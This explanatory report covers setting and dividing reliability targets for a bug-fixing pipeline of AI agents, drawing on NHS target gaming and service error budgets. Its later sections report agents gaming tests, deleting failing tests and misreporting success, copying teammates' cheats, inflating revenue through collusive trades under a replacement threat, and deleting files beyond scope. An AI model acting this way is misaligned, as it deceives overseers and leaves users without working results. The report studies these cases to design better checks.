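Most of this advice comes from services where a retry repeats one small request, but an agent's retry can be much larger. Suppose a release fails and the orchestrator sends the bug back to the planner for a new plan. If each of the five agents makes 20 model calls, the new attempt takes 100 calls. If the system allows up to four attempts at the whole task and four at each call, one bug report could cause 1,600 calls instead of 100.

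Each call can also use more resources. In one outage at Spotify, the service wrote extra debugging records for requests that timed out. Huang and colleagues count this as a form of amplification because it increased the average resources used per request. Similarly, an agent's second attempt takes more computation when its prompt includes the full record of the first.

Bringing in a new group of agents adds still more load. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had groups of one to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent fell until groups reached about eight members and then rose, but total tokens rose throughout. An orchestrator that responds to failure by assigning a larger group therefore uses more tokens overall, even if each agent uses fewer. The experiment used one model, and these token counts don't show whether the larger groups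 did better work.

A new plan can be worth the extra work, since it may succeed where repeating the same steps would fail again. But if the first attempt failed because a tool was overloaded, a new plan only adds load. Google recommends that an overloaded service return a distinct error to signal callers to hold back. This probably matters more for agents, because a model can't easily tell from a plain timeout whether the tool was busy or the approach was bad. The model may then switch to a different tool that depends on the same database.

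Replanning can also get around a retry limit, because the limit counts repeated calls and a new plan makes different ones, which count as first attempts. To prevent this, the company can give each task a single budget of calls or tokens across all its plans and agents, and send the task to a person when the budget runs out. When the orchestrator starts a new group, it also has to cancel the old one, including any agents that the old group started. Google gives the same advice for hedged requests, because cancelled work can otherwise continue deeper in the system. Whole-task budgets extend a method that works in ordinary services, but the experiments on agents have not yet tested how well they prevent overload.

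## How people have gamed service targets

Shared parts can become overloaded even when everyone is trying to do good work, but people who have to meet a target may also game it, which means raising the measured number without improving what it stands for. Governments and employers set targets for people long before companies set them for AI agents, so there is already a theory of when targets distort work, and a lot of evidence from the English health service.

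### Rewarding one of two tasks

When two tasks compete for a worker's time and the employer can measure only one, rewarding the measured task draws effort away from the other. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out how strong the reward should be.

In their model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task, and each further hour costs the worker more than the last. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus in proportion to an imperfect measure of the first task. The worker dislikes uncertain pay but will do some work without any bonus. If the measure happens to be accurate, the best bonus for an hour of the measured task is

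V₁ − d × V₂,

where V₁ is the value to the employer of one more hour on the measured task, V₂ is the value of an hour on the unmeasured task, and d is the number of hours of unmeasured work that the additional hour displaces.

Suppose an engineer closes bug reports and checks that old fixes still work, but the company counts only the closed reports. An extra hour of either task is worth $60. If an hour of closing reports displaces half an hour of checking, the best bonus for that hour is $60 − 0.5 × $60, or $30. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is zero. If closing reports instead makes checking easier, so that each hour leads to an extra quarter of an hour of checks, the best bonus rises to $75. The bonus should be smaller when the measure is less accurate, because the engineer's pay then depends more on luck.

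In the extreme case, the engineer doesn't care how they divide the day between closing reports and checking, and the product is worthless without checks. With a fixed wage, the engineer will divide the hours as the company asks. Any bonus for closing reports, however small, gives the engineer a reason to stop checking altogether, so the fixed wage is better. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common. Homeowners can't easily measure care and attention to detail, whereas commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, and their contracts often include such rewards.

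The model is about people, who get tired and want money. It applies fairly directly to the engineers who tune an AI agent, since they have limited hours and a reason to spend them on whatever counts toward the agent's 98% target.

Kelman and Friedman (2007), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, call this kind of neglect effort substitution and distinguish it from gaming, which makes performance on the measured task look better than it is. Both are reasons to expect Goodhart's law to apply. Under this law, a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control people, because those people change their behaviour.

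### Targets in the English health service

From 2001, the English government published star ratings for trusts, the organisations that run the National Health Service's hospitals and ambulances. Each trust received one score based on about 50 targets, a few of which mattered most, and managers of trusts with poor scores risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) collected the evidence on how trusts responded.

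Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. This target had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40%. It became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

Some of the improvement existed only in the records. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. Normally, the number of responses declines unevenly as response time increases. In the corrected records it spiked at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine. Trusts also had some choice in what they measured. The share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%, and the rules were unclear about when to start the clock.

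Hospitals had a four-hour target for a patient's stay in the emergency department. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the limit. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in more staff and cancelled operations during the period that counted towards the rating. Another target required hospitals to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours of admission, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

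Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of emergency patients were dealt with within the four-hour limit, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been. The gap of 19 percentage points needs an explanation, although the survey doesn't prove that the official figure was false, because patients may misremember how long they waited.

Government auditors found that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists for planned treatment, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. A second audit spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

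The worst documented harm came from effort substitution. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its incident records showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number is probably higher.

In the studies Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations appear to have gamed their targets. Nobody audited the data systematically, so Bevan and Hood couldn't estimate the true share or how much of the reported improvement was real.

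### What the targets did for patients

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) tested whether patients actually waited less. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, they compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but no comparable penalties. They subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England to remove trends common to both countries. The targets cut the proportion of people on the list who had waited more than six months by about 20%, and the proportion who had waited more than 12 months by about 60%.

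That study couldn't test for side effects, so the same team looked for them in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), using records of patients who received planned treatment. Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by 13 days, and the 90th percentile fell by 55 days. Planned admissions rose by 11%. Hospitals showed no sign of treating fewer emergency patients or sending planned patients home sooner. The death rate within 30 days of admission did not increase, and among heart-attack patients it fell by 2.1 percentage points.

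The team did find some manipulation of the lists. Hospitals could suspend patients, for example as not medically ready, or remove them from the list, and neither group counted towards the target. When the share of waiting patients who were about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage point, suspensions rose by about 2% and removals by about 2.7%. Admissions also rose, by just under 1%.

Propper and colleagues conclude that the suspensions and removals were either better list management or too few to affect patients' health overall. They measure waits from the decision to admit a patient to the admission itself, so suspending someone wouldn't shorten the recorded wait. But their data omit anyone who left the list and never reached hospital, and the mortality figures cover only patients whom hospitals treated, so the study can't rule out harm to the people most exposed to the manipulation.

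Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, the published version of their earlier paper, studied the four-hour target at all 155 English hospital trusts with emergency departments. They found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) found that the four-hour target distorted emergency care but also reduced deaths. Departures from emergency departments spiked at four hours, and the researchers compared this pattern with an estimate of what it would have been without the target. The target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes on average. It also led doctors to admit more patients, and many of these admissions seem to have been made only to meet the target, since the patients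 received little further care. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, an IFS summary of the same research, estimates that the target led to about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13, counting deaths within a year of the visit.

The estimate assumes that doctors' choices about which patients to hurry did not bias the comparison. Gruber and colleagues checked this against the patient characteristics they could observe and found little difference, but doctors may have noticed things that the data don't include. The researchers also found that the fall in deaths varied with how much time patients saved and not with the increase in admissions, which supports faster care as the cause.

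Bevan later argued that the targets had brought real improvements, taking the "no" side of a published debate, *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009). This is consistent with his earlier work, because a target can improve a service on average while some of the organisations under it falsify their figures. The favourable studies also concern hospital waits, so they don't show that the ambulance records were accurate.

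### Four ways to raise an availability figure

Availability is the share of requests that a service answers successfully. A team can raise this figure without fixing anything. Suppose a team runs a customer-records service with an availability target of 99.5%. In one month the service receives 1,000,000 requests and fails 10,000 of them, all during two busy hours.

| How the team counts | Requests counted | Failures counted | Reported availability |
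|---|---|---|---|
| Every request, measured by the caller | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99.0% |
| Timeouts left out as invalid | 994,000 | 4,000 | 99.6% |
| A failure and its successful retry count as one success | 992,000 | 2,000 | 99.8% |
| Average of the 720 hourly rates | – | – | 99.9% |
| Measured at the team's own servers | 993,000 | 3,000 | 99.7% |

In the second row, the team leaves out 6,000 callers who hung up before the service could answer, arguing that their requests weren't valid. These callers probably hung up because the service was slow. The hospitals' suspended patients also disappeared from the count, although they still needed treatment.

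Counting a failure and its successful retry as a single success can be fairer when the retry takes a fraction of a second, because the user never notices. It is misleading if the user had to come back 40 minutes later. Timing each request from the first attempt to the final answer distinguishes the two cases.

The hourly average understates the outage because it gives a quiet hour at night the same weight as a busy one. The service failed half its requests in each of the two bad hours and none in the other 718, so its average hourly success rate was 99.86%. Counting all requests equally avoids this problem, although one very active user can still dominate the result unless the company also weights it by user.

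The last row leaves out 7,000 requests that failed in a gateway before reaching the team's servers. If someone else runs the gateway, it makes sense to exclude those failures when judging the team, but not when judging the service. Hospitals that held patients in ambulances outside left out waiting time in the same way, since the four-hour clock had not started.

A team can set a misleading boundary for what counts as success without meaning to deceive anyone. The engineers on Crous and colleagues' report-generating service may have counted queued requests as successes because that was easy to measure. It is unclear how often software teams choose such definitions to make their performance look better.

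Other common measures are just as easy to game. On Google's podcast about reliability, Brian Singer of Nobl9, which sells software for managing service objectives, called the number of incidents and the average time to repair them poor proxies for what customers experience. Suppose a team has five one-hour outages, for an average repair time of 60 minutes. If it also starts logging 20 one-minute glitches, the average falls to about 13 minutes, though customers are no better off.

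Singer and Hidalgo also said that objectives fail when someone else imposes them, because meeting them becomes a box-ticking exercise. They want the teams that write and run the code to set their own. Teams probably take objectives more seriously when they set them, but this also lets them choose the definitions others use to judge them. Hidalgo suggests that a product manager own objectives that span several teams. A company could extend this by having someone who answers to users approve every exclusion and choose where measurement begins.

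### What made gaming easy and what exposed it

The English trusts supplied much of the data the government used to rate them. Most of the evidence of gaming came from outside checks such as spot audits, inspections and patient surveys. Nine trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, and five of these cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders.

A company can run a similar check by drawing recorded successes at random and asking the users whether their problem is gone. If 5% of recorded successes are false, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are false, the chance falls to 45%, so small audits are best at detecting widespread gaming.

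A fixed cut-off encourages people to focus on cases close to it. Medical Xpress (2023) reported on a study of a later English target, which gave hospitals 18 weeks to treat patients. The researchers suggest that hospitals near the target act to meet it, while those further away see no point in trying. They recommend checking routinely for such effects, which requires the full distribution of results, not just the percentage within the limit. A spike at the limit shows that people are responding to it, but doesn't show whether they changed their work or their records. At the ambulance trusts they changed the records, whereas in the emergency departments many patients did leave sooner.

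The limit on waits for planned treatment worked differently because it fell in steps, from 18 months in 2001 to six months at the end of 2005. Waits did not cluster just below it. Keeping them there would have been of little use, since the limit would be lower the next year. Tightening targets can encourage people to hold back if each new target depends on the last result. Soviet factory managers learned to exceed their plans by 5% but never by 25%, because a large surplus would have raised the next plan. The English government announced its schedule years ahead, which removed that reason to hold back.

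People can game a measurement more easily when they know about it in advance. Hospitals could bring in staff for the weeks that counted only because they knew which weeks those were. Bevan and Hood recommend random checks, with rules that the authorities explain in general but not in enough detail for people to evade them. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are switched on.

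The same problem affects statistical alarms. A method tested on old records would have identified Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered at least 215 patients, as early as 1988. Bevan and Hood argue that if he had known the threshold, he would probably have kept his numbers below it.

Paired measures cover work that the target leaves out. Counting follow-up appointments as well as new ones would have exposed the delays at the eye clinic. Propper and colleagues found the list manipulation because English hospitals reported suspensions and removals as well as waits. In the bug-fixing pipeline, the company could pair the number of reports closed with the share that customers reopen, and availability with the number of requests the team excluded.

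These checks exposed gaming, but the English studies don't test whether the checks reduced it. Bevan and Hood say only that their proposals could plausibly do so. A paired measure can itself become a target, and some important work will always go unmeasured.

The remaining option is to attach weaker consequences to the target, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests, but performance can then suffer. Scotland had a 12-month guarantee but no strong penalties for missing it, and its long waits grew longer while England's fell.

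## How AI agents meet a target without doing the task

Unlike the ambulance staff who "corrected" their response times, who knew which number they had to improve, an AI agent can improve a number it has never seen, because the people who build and run it use that number to shape its behaviour. AI researchers call this kind of gaming reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) traces it to measuring a proxy for what people want, such as whether code passes tests rather than whether it works.

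### Instructions, training and selection

A target can shape an agent in three ways. The company can write it into the agent's instructions, a developer can use it as the reward when training the model, or the company can use it to choose which version of the agent to keep.

An instruction can require a result or merely make it attractive. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares these two kinds of instruction, keeping the tools, files and rules the same. In one version, the user insists that an analysis show statistical significance, while in the other, the user says only that a lot depends on a good result. An agent that falsifies data in the first version may just be obeying, but in the second, nobody asked for a particular result.

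Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a model a high reward. If weakening a test earns as much as fixing the bug, the model can learn to do either. A company that buys the model gets the resulting habits even though it didn't choose the reward. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) summarises research in which models learned to cheat pervasively during training, then sabotaged safety research and cooperated with hackers. Telling the models that the cheating was acceptable reduced the other misbehaviour.

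Choosing an agent's instructions by score can produce gaming even if the agent never sees the score. Suppose an engineer writes 20 versions of the coder's instructions, tries each on the same bugs, and keeps the version whose changes pass the tests most often. None of the versions mentions a score. One contains the line "leave the tests in a clean state". The engineer meant this as advice about tidiness, but it leads the coder to delete failing tests. With that version, 97% of changes pass, compared with about 90% for the others, so the engineer keeps it.

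This becomes more likely as the engineer tries more versions. If 5% of versions have such a side effect and always score higher than the others, the chance of ending up with one is 1 − 0.95^n for n versions, which is 5% for one version, 23% for five and 64% for 20.

Selection went wrong when Bedi and colleagues chose a gatherer for their medical system, though no agent broke a rule to get selected. The model could benefit from ordering few tests without knowing its score.

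The remedy therefore depends on whether the target affects the coder through its instructions or through the selection of versions. Removing the target from the instructions doesn't change how versions are selected. To fix selection, the engineer has to choose versions by a result that the coder can't alter, such as whether the bug is gone for the person who reported it.

### Three scores that rise together

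Suppose the bug-fixing company scores its planner on the share of reports that end in a release, its coder on the share of changes that pass the tests, and its reviewer on the share of reviews finished within ten minutes. Over several months, engineers adjust each agent separately and keep whatever raises its score.

The planner starts to write narrower plans. When a customer reports wrong tax on both invoices and refunds, the planner plans a repair for the invoices only. The coder starts to loosen tests that its changes fail, and the reviewer approves changes after a quick look. The table shows hypothetical results for 1,000 reports in the first and last months.

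| Result | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Planner: reports that end in a release | 90% | 97% |
| Coder: changes that pass the tests | 93% | 98% |
| Reviewer: reviews finished within ten minutes | 85% | 99% |
| Releases that fix only part of the problem | 20 | 130 |
| Releases that passed only because of a weakened test | 0 | 60 |
| Releases with other defects | 10 | 20 |
| **Working fixes** | **870** | **760** |

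Every agent's score has risen, but customers get 110 fewer working fixes and the company detects fewer of the failures. In the first month, 130 reports didn't end in a working fix, and the company knew about 100 of them because the changes had failed the tests or the review. In the last month, there were 240 failures and the company knew about 30. Silent failures, the ones the company doesn't know about, rose from 30 to 210.

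Each change also makes the others worse. A narrow plan is easier to code and quicker to review, and a careful reviewer would have noticed many of the weakened tests. Suppose the reviewer, at its old pace, would have caught 40 of the 60 bad releases that resulted from weakened tests. An engineer who tested the new coder with the old reviewer would then have seen only 20 of them.

The reviewer's reviews are in fact faster, so it hasn't falsified anything. It spends less effort on work that nobody measures, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts for people. When the coder weakens tests, that is closer to altering the ambulance records.

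Agents in real use sometimes do what the coder does here. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of them. In one, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. In others, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. At that rate, 20 of the company's 1,000 monthly reports would be affected, which is far below the invented figures but still two-fifths of an error budget of 50.

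Users also complain about agents that meet a target without doing the task. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of incidents with AI agents, including 45 of test tampering and 87 of faked metrics. The reports are unverified, and complaints don't measure how often agents behave well.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

Agents in a team can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments covering six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

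Each agent received a programming problem with visible tests, one of which was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were told not to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Breaking these rules to pass the faulty test counted as cheating, but submitting a general formula that happened to fit the tests counted as honest. A program flagged suspicious submissions, which language models then checked without knowing the agent's experimental condition.

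Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts work that passes the visible tests. Of the single agents given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that weren't given it. The sentence only defines what counts as success, without setting a quota or promising a reward. Most per-agent targets that a company writes into instructions also define what counts as success.

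Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment with several models, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record held no accepted cheat and 86% of the time when it held one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

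An accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that the system permits cheating or by providing code that works. The experiments support both explanations. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered even though the code was identical. But 68% is still high for a cheat marked as punished in the record. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

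Cheating also carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Starting each task in a new conversation may therefore be a simple precaution, although the agent loses whatever else it has learned.

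In the largest experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. But the cheating occurred on only one of the two programming problems, and all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the other, so 44% isn't a general rate for agents with a cheating neighbour.

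### How closely the experiments resemble real work

Vaid's tasks differ from most real work because an honest agent could not pass. A company's coder can usually fix the bug and pass the tests, but it faces a similar situation when a test is out of date, the planner has misread the report, or the bug is too hard. Those cases may be a small share of the work, but they determine whether an agent reaches 98%.

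The problems were short and self-contained, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. About 80% of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Exposure to an accepted cheat had an effect in the same direction in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

In a Google DeepMind experiment, agents found a way to cheat that no experimenter had supplied, though this is a single case. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents were working together on 71 open mathematical problems and had solved 37 correctly when one of them discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. Over the next 27 minutes, the exploit spread through the agents' shared library, and the group falsely "solved" the remaining 34. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted the exploit under competitive pressure.

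Flawed checks are common enough to give agents opportunities to pass without doing the task. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five agent benchmarks, in which three models found ways to pass 22% of the tasks without doing the work. The auditors had told the models to look for shortcuts, so the 22% figure measures how often shortcuts exist, not how often agents would take them unprompted.

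### Differences between models

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

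| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even a low rate of cheating matters in a pipeline. If each of five agents independently cheats 4.1% of the time, at least one cheats on 19% of tasks. If each cheats 0.8% of the time, at least one cheats on 4% of tasks. Real tasks probably offer fewer opportunities to cheat than the scenarios do, so these percentages illustrate how the rates combine and don't predict what a company would see.

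Gray Swan's definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using. The deletion did harm without falsifying a score, so the rates cover more than gaming in the narrow sense. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ties cheating more closely to stated limits, counting actions that are outside the task's scope or explicitly prohibited by the rules.

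The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be due to chance, but those between neighbours could be. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. It pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

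How models rank on cheating also depends on the test. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran four models on three tests of cheating. On one test, all four cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks, and on another, none cheated on more than 2%. GLM-5.2 cheated the most on Roth and colleagues' own test and the least on the test where rates were 78% or higher. A company can use published rates to rule out the worst models, but it has to test the rest against its own checks.

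### Changing the target

*CoffeeBench* (2026), from researchers at Sakana AI and KPMG AZSA, is the closest thing to an experiment on business targets. Six AI agents run two farms, two coffee roasters and two shops in a simulated market. The researchers saw no misconduct when they told the agents only to earn as much as possible.

The researchers then gave both roasters a hard target of $20,000 in revenue, more than any model had reached without one, and told them they would be replaced if they missed it. When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, the two sold each other the same quantity of coffee at about 60 times the market price in all three runs. Each booked $30,000 in revenue from the exchange with no real gain. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the rival roaster, GPT-6 Astra proposed the same kind of exchange, and Claude declined because the trade would have no economic substance.

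Two GPT-6 Astra agents given a target for net income made similar trades in all three runs, because coffee bought at an absurd price stayed on the books at that price. After the researchers added a rule that revalued stock at the end of the period, inflated trades fell to one run in three. But the agents began to hold back coffee from the shops and sell it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

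The instructions came close to inviting this behaviour, because they described every other measure as irrelevant and left the method entirely to the agent. There were also only three runs per condition. Still, adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or prohibited fraud removed the inflated trades. The agents then turned to legitimate methods such as selling coffee below cost, so a target can damage the business even when no agent cheats.

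### Changing the instructions

Roth and colleagues measured the effect of instructions more precisely. They planted a folder containing the solution and the grading tests in each of 89 programming tasks, varied only one instruction, and recorded whether the agent opened those files. The table gives the share of runs in which it did.

| Model | No instruction | Avoid unintended shortcuts | Don't exploit a possible information leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
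|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The general warning cut the rate roughly in half for four of the models. Gemini's rate rose, although one run per task is too few to rule out chance. The specific prohibitions worked much better, but a company usually has to rely on the general warning because it doesn't know in advance which shortcuts its agents will find.

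In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found a similar pattern with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but cheating rose in four models. Without such instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A company that counted passes would have overstated the models' success by more than 50%.

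Some of this apparent cheating may come from unclear rules. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without it. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra's "ability to play chess" on a computer that also held a chess program. The model used the program in all 20 games. When the instructions defined its ability as its own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the program in none of five games. The test was small, but it suggests defining success clearly before concluding that an agent has cheated. Unclear rules don't excuse Vaid's agents, whose instructions explicitly prohibited what they did.

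### Changing the checks

Designers can remove a shortcut instead of relying on the agent not to take it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a verification step. Simple changes that closed off shortcuts cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before. The bug-fixing company could similarly stop the coder from editing the tests that determine its score.

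Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which the agent can't see. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language model reading the code detected clear cases of cheating well, and that hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Hidden tests may still be useful in a team if they prevent the system from labelling a cheat as accepted, since that label made other agents far more likely to copy it.

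Warnings between agents also work best before a cheat has been accepted. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated if the shared record showed the cheat without a label, but 82% did if it showed the cheat as accepted. A tester that finds a fault in the tests should therefore be able to stop the coder's change from counting as a success until someone investigates. Vaid suggests that removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but hasn't tested this.

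Difficult tasks need the most attention. Roth and colleagues found more cheating on harder tasks, and some models in Thaman's study that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. If an agent can't honestly reach 98% on the hardest bugs, it needs a way to report that it is stuck without lowering its score. Counting these reports separately, like the plans the coder returns to the planner, would remove one reason to cheat. It would also give agents an easy way to avoid hard work, so the company would have to check a sample of the abandoned tasks to see whether they were impossible.

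## Dividing one error budget among the agents

The bug-fixing company set a 98% target for each agent without deriving it from its 95% target for finished tasks. Working backwards from 95%, the company would need a much stricter target of about 99.5% per agent if it reserved half of its error budget for failures that belong to no single agent. This method comes from engineers who run online services, who also agree in advance on what a team will do when its budget runs out.

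### When the budget runs out

Google wants three groups to accept an objective before anyone relies on it. Product managers must agree that it is good enough for users, developers must agree to reduce risk once the error budget is gone, and operators must agree that they can meet it without exhausting themselves. If one group won't enforce the policy, all three revise the objective or the indicator. Google's *Embracing Risk* has product managers set the objective and a monitoring system measure performance, so neither developers nor operators judge their own work.

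*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a model policy for an online game. If the game has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent bugs. The freeze applies whatever the cause, but the team must also work on reliability if its own code or procedures used up the budget. It may keep building features if the cause was a company-wide network problem or a service run by another team that has frozen its own releases. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must write a review that includes at least one top-priority repair. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation.

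Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a release freeze, the changes pile up and almost inevitably cause a series of broken releases afterwards. A freeze can also come too late. In a scenario from Google Cloud, developers release a fix on day 16 of a problem, but it doesn't work. By then, they can't practically reverse two weeks of daily releases. The engineers don't stop releasing until day 20, when the service exceeds its 30-day error budget.

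A freeze on changes probably helps agents less than it helps ordinary services, where changes cause most outages (roughly 70%, according to Thurgood). If the coder fails on 2% of bugs because they are too hard for its model, freezing the model and its instructions keeps the failure rate at 2%. The company would need to exempt changes that address the cause, as *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) does. It could reduce failures sooner by sending the kinds of bug the coder fails on most often to people.

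### Fifty-three minutes a year

Treynor and colleagues divide the error budget of a service that should be available 99.99% of the time. The service may be down for 0.01% of the year, or 53 minutes. It has five critical dependencies, each available 99.999% of the time. If their outages never overlap, they take up 0.005% of the year, or 26 minutes, which leaves 27 minutes for the service's own faults.

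The service runs in five separate sections. Its engineers expect one outage a year that affects all five and three that each affect one, which is equivalent to 1.6 full outages (1 + 3 × 0.2). Dividing 27 minutes by 1.6 gives about 17 minutes to detect and repair each outage. Monitoring has two minutes to detect it, the engineer on call has five to start work, and ten remain for the repair.

Engineers can use this calculation to check whether 99.99% is realistic, because they know whether they can usually repair an outage in ten minutes. If they can't, they can try to have fewer outages, limit each one to fewer users, or publish a lower objective. Treynor and colleagues think a lower objective is often the right choice.

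The rule of the extra 9 follows from the same arithmetic. A typical service has five to ten critical dependencies. If its owners keep half of the error budget for their own faults, each dependency gets between a twentieth and a tenth of the total budget. A service with a 99.99% target therefore needs dependencies that reach at least 99.999%.

Treynor and colleagues count each component once, at whatever depth it appears, because its failure causes the service only one outage, even though it may take several other components down with it. A dependency's own dependencies therefore don't need two extra 9s, nor the next layer three. They would if every service had ten dependencies that it shared with no other service, but four layers would then contain 1,111 services. In practice, the same few components appear repeatedly.

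AWS's *Availability with dependencies* cautions that multiplying published availability figures gives only a rough order of magnitude. Suppliers often do better than they promise, so a service built on two or three dependencies that each promise 99.99% can still reach 99.99%. Dividing the error budget is useful for setting limits, but the company still has to measure the availability of the whole service.

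### From 50 failed reports to 99.5% per agent

With an objective of 95% and 1,000 reports a month, the company may fail 50 reports. It could divide them like this:

| Part of the system | Failed reports allowed per month |
|---|---|
| Five agents | 5 each, 25 in total |
| Handoffs between agents | 15 |
| Model provider | 5 |
| Other shared services, such as the code repository | 5 |
| **Total** | **50** |

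Five failures in 1,000 is a failure rate of 0.5%, so each agent needs a success rate of 99.5%. The rule of the extra 9 gives the same target, since 0.5% is a tenth of 5%. The handoff share covers failures like the wrong tax on the invoice, where every agent met its own definition of success.

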